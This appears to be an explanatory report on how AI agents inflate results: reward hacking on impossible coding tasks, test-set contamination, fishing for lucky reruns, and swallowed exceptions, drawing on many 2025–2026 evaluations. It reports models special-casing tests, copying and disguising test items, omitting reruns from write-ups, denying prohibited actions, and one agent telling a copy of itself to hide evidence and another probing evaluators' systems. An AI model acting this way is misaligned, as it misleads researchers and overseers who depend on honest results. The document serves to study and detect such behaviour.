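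Letting models submit several times with feedback, which is how research agents work, also raised the shortcut rate. Averaged over all the models, it rose from 33% to 38% on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, while the pass rate on the solvable ones rose from 80% to 83%.

On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. This also greatly reduced shortcuts by OpenAI's models. GPT-5's shortcut rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Opus 4.1's changed much less. In the main experiment, the prompt had told agents to stop at a flawed test, but the software kept returning the failed tests and asking for another attempt, so agents had no way to follow that instruction.

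### Measurements on 2026 models

*Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, a forum post about tasks that ask agents to speed up real software, argues that models exploit the evaluation on difficult but solvable problems as well as impossible ones. This matters because critics of impossible tasks object that researchers rarely give an agent contradictory tests. Opportunities for such exploits are common. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a command line, and found that frontier models could pass 323 of them, or 16%, with a shortcut. That figure doesn't measure how often an agent would take a shortcut unprompted.

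Developers still test models on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's hacking rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged hacking. The corresponding rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%, so the prompt reduced hacking more in the newer model. Such figures can contain mistakes, and Anthropic had to correct the impossible-task numbers in its 2025 system card.

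Shortcuts now affect what evaluators can conclude about a model. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed parts of a secret test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. In its system card for the model, as quoted by Research & Development World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating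 on tasks and fabricating research results".

The rate depends heavily on the task. Rogero reports that METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 attempt to hack about 80% of its runs on an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing their source code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found much lower rates in cybersecurity exercises, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* calls the institute's figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases. The figures also include behaviour such as searching the internet for solutions, which is neither special-casing nor altered scoring.

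More capable models cheat more in some studies but not in others. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among Claude models. Rogero cites another benchmark, *SpecBench*, on which more capable models cheated less. AISI found no clear trend and suggests that a model's particular training matters more than its general ability.

It is unclear how far any of these rates apply to research papers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) re-analysed 540 judgments of papers that nine agents had written on fifteen open research problems. The criteria meant to catch overt cheating, including hard-coded values, almost never detected any. A language model had made the original judgments and could have missed well-hidden cases. But a low rate is also plausible, because an open research problem has no test with a known answer for the agent to special-case.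 The high rates come from settings where an automatic check decides whether the agent succeeds, and they are most relevant to research that uses such a check.

### Whether the shortcuts amount to deception

It is reasonable to call these shortcuts deception if, in the same run, the agent had the instruction, its reasoning shows that it knew the method was unwanted, and it reported success anyway. People who use the word usually rely on these three claims, but the evidence for them often comes from different runs, and sometimes from different models.

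#### The agent had the instruction

The easiest claim to check is that agents disobeyed an instruction, since the prompt is on record. *ImpossibleBench* instructed agents in capital letters not to change the tests, and agents changed them anyway. It is harder to show that the instructions were clear. The loosest prompt told agents to implement the specification and pass all the tests. Doing both was impossible, so agents had to disregard part of the request.

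A researcher's purpose can also be obvious to a person without appearing in the prompt. If an agent is asked to raise a score and can edit the scoring script, most researchers would consider it cheating to edit the script, but they may not have written that in the prompt. METR notes that the wording of tasks and surrounding prompts can affect the rates it observes.

#### The agent knew the method was unwanted

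The most direct evidence comes from the reasoning that models write out before they act. Rogero reproduces excerpts from OpenAI models in training, including "we could fudge by making analyze worthless and always verifying as true". In another excerpt, a model writes that the tests only check a return value, proposes skipping the real computation and ends with "Let's hack". Programmers use "hack" for any crude workaround, so the word alone is weak evidence of cheating, but a plan to make a verification function always return "true" is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

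AISI likewise saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it. In many other runs, the models wrote nothing about the action. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write, and it rarely wrote any for the step that AISI classified as cheating. AISI could not make the comparison for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

When a model mentions the shortcut in its reasoning, it may present it as acceptable. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman concluded that models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, Opus 4.1 had to make a database tool prefer new option names to outdated ones. The model instead kept preferring an outdated name, as the altered test required, and justified this as backward compatibility.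 Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

Written reasoning is therefore better evidence that a model knew what it was doing than that it didn't. It may also become less informative if developers train models to leave out suspicious thoughts. Rogero describes research in which penalising such thoughts led models to hide their plans while continuing to hack.

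#### The agent reported success

A passing test implies that the code works, but benchmarks such as *ImpossibleBench* measure whether tests pass, not what the agent tells its user. Some agents document the shortcut in the code. GPT-5 wrote an equality check that accepted any string and explained it in a comment that began "Compare equal to any string to satisfy tests". Such a comment suggests that the agent was not trying to hide the shortcut from people who read the code, but it does not help a user who reads only the final summary.

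When AISI asked models directly whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described the action as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged what they had done but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules. A false denial is stronger evidence of deception than such a misunderstanding, so studies need to count the two separately.

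Clearer evidence of concealment comes from outside these tests. METR says the incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which found that agents often lied about whether they had succeeded or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. These findings make deception a realistic explanation for some shortcuts, but they cannot show that a particular special-cased test was meant to deceive.

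#### Inability

An agent that cannot solve a task can still get a passing result by taking a shortcut. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. Thaman found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start to hack on harder versions.

AISI came across an impossible task because someone had misconfigured an exercise. The model kept trying, even running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It looked for another route because it couldn't solve the exercise, but that doesn't explain why it went so far.

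In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 and o3 took fewer shortcuts when they could ask for help, which suggests that they often took them because they had no accepted way to report failure. The same problem may explain why agents invent data after a failed download. However, this cannot be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.1 continued to take shortcuts when it could have asked for help. Models also took more shortcuts on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Zhong and colleagues suspect that an agent needs to understand a codebase before it can cheat its tests, so more skilled agents may have more opportunities to cheat.

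#### Ambiguous instructions

If agents misread the request, a clearer request should fix the problem. It largely did for GPT-5 on the puzzles, where the strict prompt nearly eliminated shortcuts. If the model had been trying to pass by any means, a few extra sentences would not have helped so much.

Ambiguous prompts explain other results less well. Under the strict prompt, o3 still cheated on 33% of the puzzles and GPT-5 on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and METR's plain requests not to cheat had no clear effect. Ambiguity probably accounts for some shortcuts in almost every study, but for most shortcuts only in studies where a clearer prompt removes them.

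#### Training that rewarded passing tests

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If a program assigns the scores and a shortcut gets a high score without doing the task, training strengthens the shortcut, even if the model doesn't understand the flaw in the program. Zhong and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which an evolutionary algorithm for landing aircraft exploited an error in the simulator. The algorithm applied a force so large that the number overflowed to zero, and it received a perfect score.

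The same thing happens with language models. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model on 180 kernel-writing tasks. The model learned to copy the reference implementation instead of writing its own, so the developers had to add strict rules to the checker. Rogero also describes a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research group, that tested what o3 did when human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences. The model favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed.

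Later training may weaken the habit without removing it. Participants in the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tentatively concluded that capability training creates a drive towards a high score, which safety training can undo or at least mask. They left open which of the two happens.

Pressure from training explains where shortcuts come from, but it doesn't rule out deception, because a model could learn to pass tests by any available means while knowing that its user would object. Rogero reports that when a model Anthropic was training learned to reward hack, it also became much more likely to deceive and to disrupt monitoring. Telling the model during training that the hacks were acceptable reduced this effect, although researchers do not fully understand why. If this is because the model no longer associated the hacks with disobedience, then its behavior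 depends on how it understands the instruction as well as on the reward.

#### The missing comparison

Each explanation makes a different prediction. If shortcuts come from ambiguity, they should disappear when the instructions are clear. If they come from having no way to report failure, they should disappear when the agent can stop. A habit from training should be weaker in a copy of the model that was never rewarded for exploits. If the agent is being deceptive, its final report should contain a false statement even though its reasoning describes the shortcut correctly.

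Researchers have made some of these changes separately, but none of the studies above makes all of them on the same tasks and records the agent's reasoning and final report each time. Outside researchers would also struggle to test the effect of training, because developers control the training data and the earlier versions of their models.

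## Leaked evaluation sets and selected runs

Leakage occurs when information from the held-out set influences training, tuning or the choice of what to report. The score then no longer measures performance on new cases, even though the data are real, the model runs and the scoring code counts correctly. Some leaks are visible in a single line of code, but those that come from choosing between runs may leave no trace in the final program.

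### Training on test items

The plainest leak adds held-out examples to the training data:

```python
train = load_birds("train") + load_birds("test")
model.fit(train)
print(accuracy(model, load_birds("test")))
```

When code adds test data to the training set, the loss falls as usual, and the score is high because the model has already trained on the answers. A reader can spot the leak if the word "test" appears in the line that builds the training data.

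Agents sometimes train on test items even when their instructions forbid it. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to improve a small language model's score on a given benchmark. The agents could use any data except the benchmark's test items. A language model then audited each run's code and data and flagged 23 cases of contamination, meaning test items in the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for none. Rank and colleagues suspect that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts, since Opus 4.6 also had the highest score. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flagged cases, so the pattern is weak.

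Some of these cases do not look accidental. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a comment that this was to "overfit to GPQA". Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training script and in one case added `_custom` to the function names but left the logic and test cases unchanged. Rank and colleagues interpret the renaming as an attempt to hide the copying.

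In another case, which looks more like a mistake, GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the evaluation questions from BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions. The public copy of BFCL stores these questions in a subset named "train", so the line that loads them looks correct, and a reviewer who searched the code for "test" would miss it. Opus 4.6 also used a public training collection that contains problems derived from HumanEval, a coding benchmark. A reader would have to know that collection's history to notice the leak.

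Contamination can greatly raise scores. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) repeated the PostTrainBench set-up without the rules against specific kinds of cheating. Agents cheated in four of five runs, and the models from those four runs scored between 70% and 99% on HumanEval after two to four hours. Under the original rules, the same base model reached 53% in ten hours. These were single runs with different time limits, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cheat, but the gap in scores is far larger than ordinary variation would produce.

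Other studies found almost no leakage of this kind. Atinafu and Cohen logged every file that the training code opened, and the code never opened a test file in their unscripted runs. The small models they used may have been less able to find and exploit the files than the agents in PostTrainBench. Test-set leakage, like other kinds of overt cheating, also almost never turned up when Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed judgments of papers on open research problems.

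### Duplicates across the split

A program can keep the training and test files apart and still leak if the two contain nearly the same examples. Suppose the bird dataset has five photographs of each individual bird:

```python
photos = load_all_photos()
shuffle(photos)
test, train = photos[:1200], photos[1200:]
```

Assigning photographs at random to the training and test sets is the standard way to split a dataset, and it puts no photograph in both sets. But if the dataset has five photographs of each bird and a fifth of all the photographs go into the test set, more than 99% of the test photographs show a bird that also appears in the training set. The model can score well by recognising that particular bird or the branch it sits on. To measure performance on new birds, the program has to assign all five photographs of a bird to the same set.

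Text has the same problem, because a paraphrased or translated test question shares few exact strings with the original. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia searched the training data of its Nemotron 3.5 language models for such questions and removed 20,671 samples. These made up 0.09% of the data checked but matched 6% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks. This contamination could happen without anyone planning it, because the training data came from many sources, some of which contained benchmark questions.

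Prasad and colleagues planted overlaps like these in their main experiment to see whether agents would use them. In one task, each source, such as a user or device, contributed many rows. Each row's target was the sum of a part predictable from the features, an offset unique to its source, and noise. The same sources appeared in the training set and the public test set, so an agent could learn each offset by averaging that source's training targets. In a second task, each public test row had near-copies in the training set with the same target. A hidden test set contained only new sources and no copies, so neither overlap could help there.

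Language models judged solutions from seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and classed 82.5% of them as reward hacking on the shared-source task and 72.5% on the near-copy task. These verdicts were consistent with the scores on the hidden set. Across the two tasks, the median rise in error from the public to the hidden set was 1.005 for solutions classed as hacking and 0.012 for the others.

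These rates include honest mistakes. The judges were told to count a solution as hacking if it showed the gap between public and hidden scores, even if the agent had reached it through ordinary optimisation. Averaging by source is also a sound method when future data will come from the same sources, and the basic prompt did not say that the sources would be new. The unclear prompt explains only part of the behaviour, though, because a second version that warned against overlapping sources and duplicates lowered the rate across all the tasks only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that reduction came from GPT-5.4.

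Six of the seven agents showed some awareness of the shortcut in what they wrote, in most of their cases that both judges classed as hacking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned whether the method was valid in 35% of its cases but submitted it anyway, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1% and usually presented the shortcut as a success.

### Preprocessing before the split

Programs usually prepare data before training, for example by rescaling the features or discarding those that seem uninformative. If the program does this before the split, the held-out examples influence the preparation:

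```python
best = most_predictive_feature(all_features, all_labels)
train, test = split(all_features[best], all_labels)
model.fit(train)
```

Test data can leak into an experiment when the code runs a preprocessing step on the full dataset before splitting it, even if the split is proper and the model never trains on a test example. Computing average brightness from all the photographs instead of only the training photographs usually changes the score very little, but choosing features by how well they match the labels can produce a good score even when the features don't predict the labels.

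If a dataset has 100 examples with random coin-flip labels and 10,000 random coin-flip features, no feature can predict the labels, but the best one will match about 69 of them by chance. If a program chooses that feature before splitting the data, the feature will also score about 69% on the test set, because the test examples were used to choose it. If the program splits first and chooses the feature from the training examples alone, the expected test score is 50%.

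This kind of leakage looks more like carelessness than cheating, and people make the same mistake. Checking which files the program opened would not catch it, because the program has a legitimate reason to read the whole dataset before splitting it.

### Tuning on the test score

Choosing settings on the test set instead of the validation set takes a change of only one variable name:

```python
for rate in [0.1, 0.03, 0.01, 0.003]:
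    model = train_model(train_set, rate)
    score = accuracy(model, test_set)     # should be validation_set
    if score > best_score:
        best_score, best_model = score, model
```

Each model learns only from the training set, and each score is correct. But the program keeps whichever model did best on these particular test photographs, and part of that model's advantage over the others is luck.

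An agent can produce the same leak without writing a loop, by editing the code, checking the test score that its evaluation script prints after each run, and keeping the edits that raise the score. The final program looks clean because it contains only one model and one evaluation. The repeated use of the test set appears only in the execution log or the code history.

Some benchmarks give agents access to test scores as part of the task. PostTrainBench forbids training on test items but gives agents a script that scores their model on the benchmark's test set, and agents run it many times. Opus 4.6 went further and identified by number the BFCL questions its model had failed, then generated training examples to address those failures. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination, although the agent did not copy the questions. The boundary of contamination is unclear because any agent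 that reacts to a test score is using information from the test set.

In Prasad and colleagues' third task, the features were noise and the labels were coin flips, so no legitimate method could beat 50% on new data. The judges classed 16.3% of these cases as hacking. Agents frequently read the test labels and used them to compare models, which the instructions forbade, but the judges did not count this as hacking if the final solution contained no trace of the leak and scored near 50% on the hidden set. The 16.3% figure therefore undercounts tuning on the test set.

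### The best of ten runs

The least visible way to get an inflated score involves no faulty code. A researcher runs ten variants of a method, trains and scores each one correctly, and reports the highest score as if there had been only one run. The size of the resulting error can be calculated statistically.

Suppose all ten variants have a true accuracy of 80%, and the program scores each on 1,000 photographs. Chance makes the measured accuracy vary with a standard error of

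√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.26 percentage points.

If the ten scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest lies on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The expected figure in the paper is therefore

80% + 1.54 × 1.26 points ≈ 81.9%.

The variants are equally good, and every number in the log is genuine. The chosen variant would score about 80% on a fresh test set of new photographs, because its higher score on the original set was due to chance.

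The extra 1.9 points matter most when the method is compared with a baseline. If the baseline also has a true accuracy of 80% but is run only once, the best of the method's ten runs beats it about ten times in eleven, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest and ten of them belong to the method.

In practice, the ten variants usually share a test set, so their scores are correlated. If the set happens to contain many easy photographs, all ten score higher, but this shared increase doesn't add to the gain from picking the best one. With a correlation of ρ between any two scores, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 lowers the reported figure from 81.9% to about 81.4%, and 0.9 lowers it to about 80.6%.

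More attempts and smaller test sets raise the expected best score. With 100 independent variants instead of ten, it is about 83%. The smallest version of Prasad and colleagues' coin-flip task had only 20 public test rows, so the best of ten random guessers would score about 67% on average. Research agents can run many more variants than a person would have patience for, and they often test on small samples to save time.

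Selecting the best run separately for each dataset inflates the result further. If ten equally good runs are scored on four datasets of 1,000 items each, the run with the best average has an expected average of about 81.0%. Picking the best run for each dataset raises that to 81.9%, but the resulting table row combines scores from different runs and doesn't describe any single model.

### Controlled experiments on two research systems

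Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data, choosing flattering metrics and selecting results by their test scores. They invented a task because the systems might have seen any public dataset during training. The task is for a model to decide whether a sequence of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles".

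#### Choice of benchmark

To isolate the choice of benchmark, they offered each system 20 datasets of graded difficulty and asked it to pick four. The datasets had random five-letter names and appeared in a new order each time. The only clue to difficulty was the best previous score on each, which was higher for easier datasets.

In 82% of the runs where Agent Laboratory chose datasets, it took the first four on the list, regardless of difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets when it could see the previous scores. It then made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18% when Luo and colleagues removed the scores. Only about a third of its research plans named a benchmark.

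#### Leakage

To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%, so a higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. They ran each system 20 times and found no case in which a system trained on test data.

One Agent Laboratory run scored 71% against a ceiling of 70%, and its code showed that it had used only part of the dataset. Another run invented a dataset, and neither run's paper disclosed the change. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or invented data in five runs, four of which scored between 97% and 100%. The mock data and undisclosed sampling in these runs raised scores more than many leaks would.

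The ceiling can also miss small leaks. Several of Agent Laboratory's models scored around 50%, which is no better than guessing on this task, so a leak that added a few points would have left them well below the ceiling. The experiment is good evidence against wholesale training on the test set but provides little evidence about subtler leaks.

#### Choice of metric

For the third experiment, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable metrics that could give different results. One gives more weight to sequences with many different shapes, and the other to sequences with many colours. They then corrupted test labels so that one metric came out lower, and checked whether the systems reported only the higher one.

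They found no sign of deliberate misuse. When the prompt listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was less flattering. When the colour metric came first, it usually reported both. In three of the ten runs where the shape metric was more flattering, it reported only that metric, but this is too few to show a preference. The AI Scientist v2 mostly reported both metrics, although in 16 of 40 runs it reported something else instead, such as its training loss.

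#### Selection by test score

Both systems failed the fourth experiment. Each generates several candidate experiments and uses a language model to score them and decide which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects, ranked so that the best in training and validation was also the best on the test set. They then reversed the test scores, left everything else unchanged, and ran the scoring step again. A system that ignored test scores would have selected the same candidates both times.

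| System | Candidate, ranked by training and validation | Chosen with original test scores | Chosen with reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst validation results about half the time when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted less, but clearly in the same direction. This reversal of scores is artificial, since real candidates rarely do badly in validation and very well on the test set. The experiment therefore shows how much weight the systems give to test scores, not how much their papers overstate results.

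This fault comes from the design of the software. The scoring step has access to the test results, which naturally leads to choosing the run with the highest score. This can happen without any agent deciding to cheat, and the resulting paper can report the chosen run accurately. Luo and colleagues also found that an AI auditor detected such faults far better with the logs and code than from the paper alone.

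### InnovationEval

Newer agents have selected runs unprompted and described doing so as they worked. The research group Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the results. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a language model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 GPU-hours to beat a strong baseline.

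When their methods made little progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents then submitted the best result for each dataset. The transcripts show that both agents recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics. Sol did not mention them in its own write-up.

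A checkpoint chosen this way may really be slightly better than the others, because training is random and some runs turn out well. But the improvement would come from repeating the training rather than from a better method, which is what the agents were asked to find. Another team that used the same method once should not expect the same improvement.

Little improvement remained after correction. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar running times and excluded the gains from reruns, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents intended to cheat, were confused or behaved incoherently. Based on the transcripts, the agents were unlikely to have been simply unaware of the problem, at least for the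 reruns.

The evaluation also had a leak. Before Epoch AI finished the report, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, although the model had searched the starting code for that name. The held-out information was the SDPO method itself, and keeping the agent offline could not remove what it had already learned.

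### Disclosed and hidden selection

Choosing the best of several runs is normal in research, and it isn't misleading if the paper discloses it. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark for innovation by agents, states that it runs each set-up three times and reports the best score among the valid submissions. *ResearchGym* (2026) labels its main result "Best@3". Readers who know the number of runs can estimate how much the selection raises the score. For three independent runs of the same set-up, the expected best score is about 0.85 between-run standard deviations above the average.

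Disclosure does not remove that inflation, however. The best of three runs fairly measures what an agent can achieve in three attempts, but not what a user would get from one. Counting only valid submissions also hides how often the agent failed to produce anything usable.

Correcting a score inflated by selection requires measuring the chosen solution again. The forum post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, about agents that compete to train an image classifier as fast as possible, measures each finished solution over 200 runs, so a solution that won through one lucky run would fall back to its average. Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a language model in as few steps as possible. A record needed a mean loss below a fixed threshold and had to pass a statistical significance test, so one good run was not enough. An agent that keeps trying will still sometimes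 pass such a test by luck.

Repeating the training with new seeds corrects for lucky runs, but not for tuning the code to the test set. If an agent has spent days adjusting its code to the same 1,000 photographs, the average score of 200 new runs on those photographs will still be too high. Only testing on new photographs can show how much of the gain came from this tuning.

Readers can use neither remedy if they don't know that a run was selected. In the earlier example, a paper that reports 81.9% from the one run it selected out of ten looks exactly like one that reports 81.9% from a single run. The number matches the code and the log, so an audit that only checks whether a run produced it would find nothing wrong. Fable 5's passing remark is a partial disclosure. An attentive reader can learn from it that reruns took place, but without the number of attempts for every metric, nobody can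 work out how much of the reported gain to subtract.

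## Swallowed exceptions, silent fallbacks and wrong formulas

Swallowed exceptions and silent fallbacks turn a failed step into a normal-looking number, and a wrong formula can produce one even when no step fails.

### How a program catches an error

When Python reaches an instruction it cannot carry out, such as opening a file that does not exist, it raises an exception. This stops the current function, then the function that called it, and so on until the whole program ends with an error message. A programmer can interrupt the chain by placing the risky step in a `try` block and adding an `except` block, or handler, which tells the program what to do instead of stopping. A handler can name the one error it expects:

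```python
try:
    photo = open_photo(path)
except FileNotFoundError:
    missing.append(path)
```

This handler deals only with missing files and keeps a list of them. If a file exists but is damaged, the program still stops. The next handler catches almost everything:

```python
def score(photo, label):
    try:
        return float(model.predict(photo) == label)
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
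```

If a damaged photograph, insufficient memory or a misspelt variable name causes an error, the code returns 0.0, which is also the score for a wrong answer. If the model fails to run on one photograph in twenty, the measured accuracy falls from 84% to about 80%, a drop too small to raise suspicion.

A fallback can also replace a whole method:

```python
try:
    features = new_method(photo)
except Exception:
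    features = old_method(photo)
```

If `new_method` fails every time, the "new method" row of the results table contains the old method's accuracy. The researcher concludes that the new idea makes no difference, although the program never tested it.

Catching errors is often sensible. A two-day experiment should not end because one network request failed, and a handler that retries the request may still get the real measurement. But the program should log each error so that someone can find the cause, and count the errors so that the researcher can see whether they matter. The paper should then report the count next to the result. Without that record, the handler hides the failure, whether or not the programmer intended this.

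### A safety evaluation with 60 timeouts

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a language model complies with harmful requests. An agent writes a program that sends the model 200 harmful prompts and classifies each reply as compliance or refusal:

```python
complied = 0
for prompt in prompts:
    try:
        reply = ask_model(prompt, timeout=30)
        complied += is_compliance(reply)
    except Exception:
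        complied += 0    # no reply, so no compliance
print(complied / len(prompts))
```

The program counts the 60 prompts that time out as refusals. The comment makes this sound reasonable, since a model that sends no reply has not helped anyone do harm. The model complies with 28 of the 140 prompts that ran.

Compliance among completed prompts: 28 / 140 = 20%

Compliance as the program reports it: 28 / 200 = 14%

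The 14% is the lowest rate consistent with the data, because it assumes the model would have refused all 60 unanswered prompts. If it would have complied with all of them, the rate would be 88 / 200, or 44%. The 20% could also be a misleading estimate for the full set. A detailed harmful answer usually takes longer to write than a one-line refusal, so the time limit may have cut off compliant replies more often than refusals.

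The error could also reverse a comparison between models. A faster model that answers all 200 prompts and complies with 36 has a rate of 18%. It would look less safe than the first model, at 14%, even though the first model complied with a larger share of the prompts it answered.

A counter in the handler and one extra line of output would have exposed the problem:

```
60 of 200 prompts failed
```

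The researcher would then probably raise the time limit and run the 60 prompts again.

Developers who train coding models face a similar problem. The model's code runs in a container, an isolated software environment, which sometimes fails to start. If the training program scores such an attempt as zero, it penalises the model for a fault in the container. *SWE-Master* (2026) excludes these attempts from training, and *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports a failed setup explicitly, "not as zero reward".

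### Evidence from AI-written code

In January 2026, Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds risk models for lenders, described a small test in IEEE Spectrum. A short Python program tried to add 1 to a column that was missing from its table. Twiss sent the error message to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for finished code without commentary. No code change could supply the missing data, so the most useful response was to reveal the problem. GPT-4 usually did this in some form, and GPT-4.1 usually printed a list of the columns that did exist. GPT-5 instead added 1 to each row's number, which ran without error and filled the new column with meaningless values.

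The test covers one error, with ten attempts per version, and Twiss judged the answers. The request to leave out commentary also prevented the models from reporting the problem in the plainest way, although the older models found other ways to report it. The result is a clear example of a silent fallback but weak evidence that newer models in general use them more.

#### Comparisons with human code

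In *AIRA*, William Parris compared far more code, using 955 files attributed to AI and 955 human-written files of similar size in the same programming languages. He built a static scanner, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. The scanner found 0.435 high-severity patterns per file in the AI code and 0.242 in the human code, a ratio of 1.8.

The AI and human files differed most clearly in exception handling, with 263 failures in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. The check for scattered fallbacks showed no real difference (33 and 35), and human files did worse on unsupervised background tasks. The comparison supports the claim that AI code swallows more exceptions, but not that it contains more silent fallbacks.

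Even the first claim is tentative. Parris worked alone and designed the checks to find what his theory predicted. The scanner counts patterns, and nobody confirmed that each one was a defect. For example, an exception handler that returns a default value may be correct for its program.

A few unusual files can also shift the result. In an earlier pilot with 300 AI-generated and 300 human-written files, a single human-written file contained 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in human TypeScript code. In Python, the language of most machine learning experiments, there was almost no difference between AI and human code in the pilot, but in the larger comparison the AI files had more than twice as many high-severity patterns.

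*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) is a stronger study of AI-written code, though it has no human comparison. It covers 302,579 commits, or saved changes, that carried an AI tool's signature in 6,299 public projects. The researchers ran standard code checkers on the files before and after each commit to separate new problems from old ones. Overly broad exception handling was the most common problem, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of all the problems in Python code.

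One case came from ArchiveBox, a program for saving copies of web pages. Claude Code had written a step that loaded a data file and carried on silently if anything went wrong. The project fixed it within hours. Two of the researchers checked 99 reported problems of all kinds by hand and judged about 86% to be real. The 41,374 cases are not all swallowed exceptions, because a handler can be too broad and still log the error.

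*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that exception-handling faults were among the most frequent defects in human-written Python, while AI-generated code had simpler, more repetitive faults such as unused parameters. It links the human faults to the complexity of mature software, so the two sets of code may not have done comparable work. Still, the results are a reason not to treat broad exception handlers as a sign of AI authorship.

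#### Tests, logs and warnings

A faulty error handler can go unnoticed for a long time because it has no effect until something else fails. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from coding agents. Tests missed error-handling code more consistently than any other kind, with miss rates of up to 81% in Python and 86% in Java.

Logs would help, but agents do not reliably write them. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) found that agents changed logging code less often than humans did in 58.4% of the 81 projects studied. When agents did change it, they wrote more log statements than humans for the same amount of code. Explicit logging instructions were rare, and agents failed to follow 67% of the constructive ones. A researcher who asks an agent to log every failure should therefore check that it has done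 so.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a prompt that tells the model to pass errors on rather than add broad exception handlers or "success-shaped fallbacks". This suggests that OpenAI considers such code common enough to warn against, although the guide doesn't include data on how often models write it.

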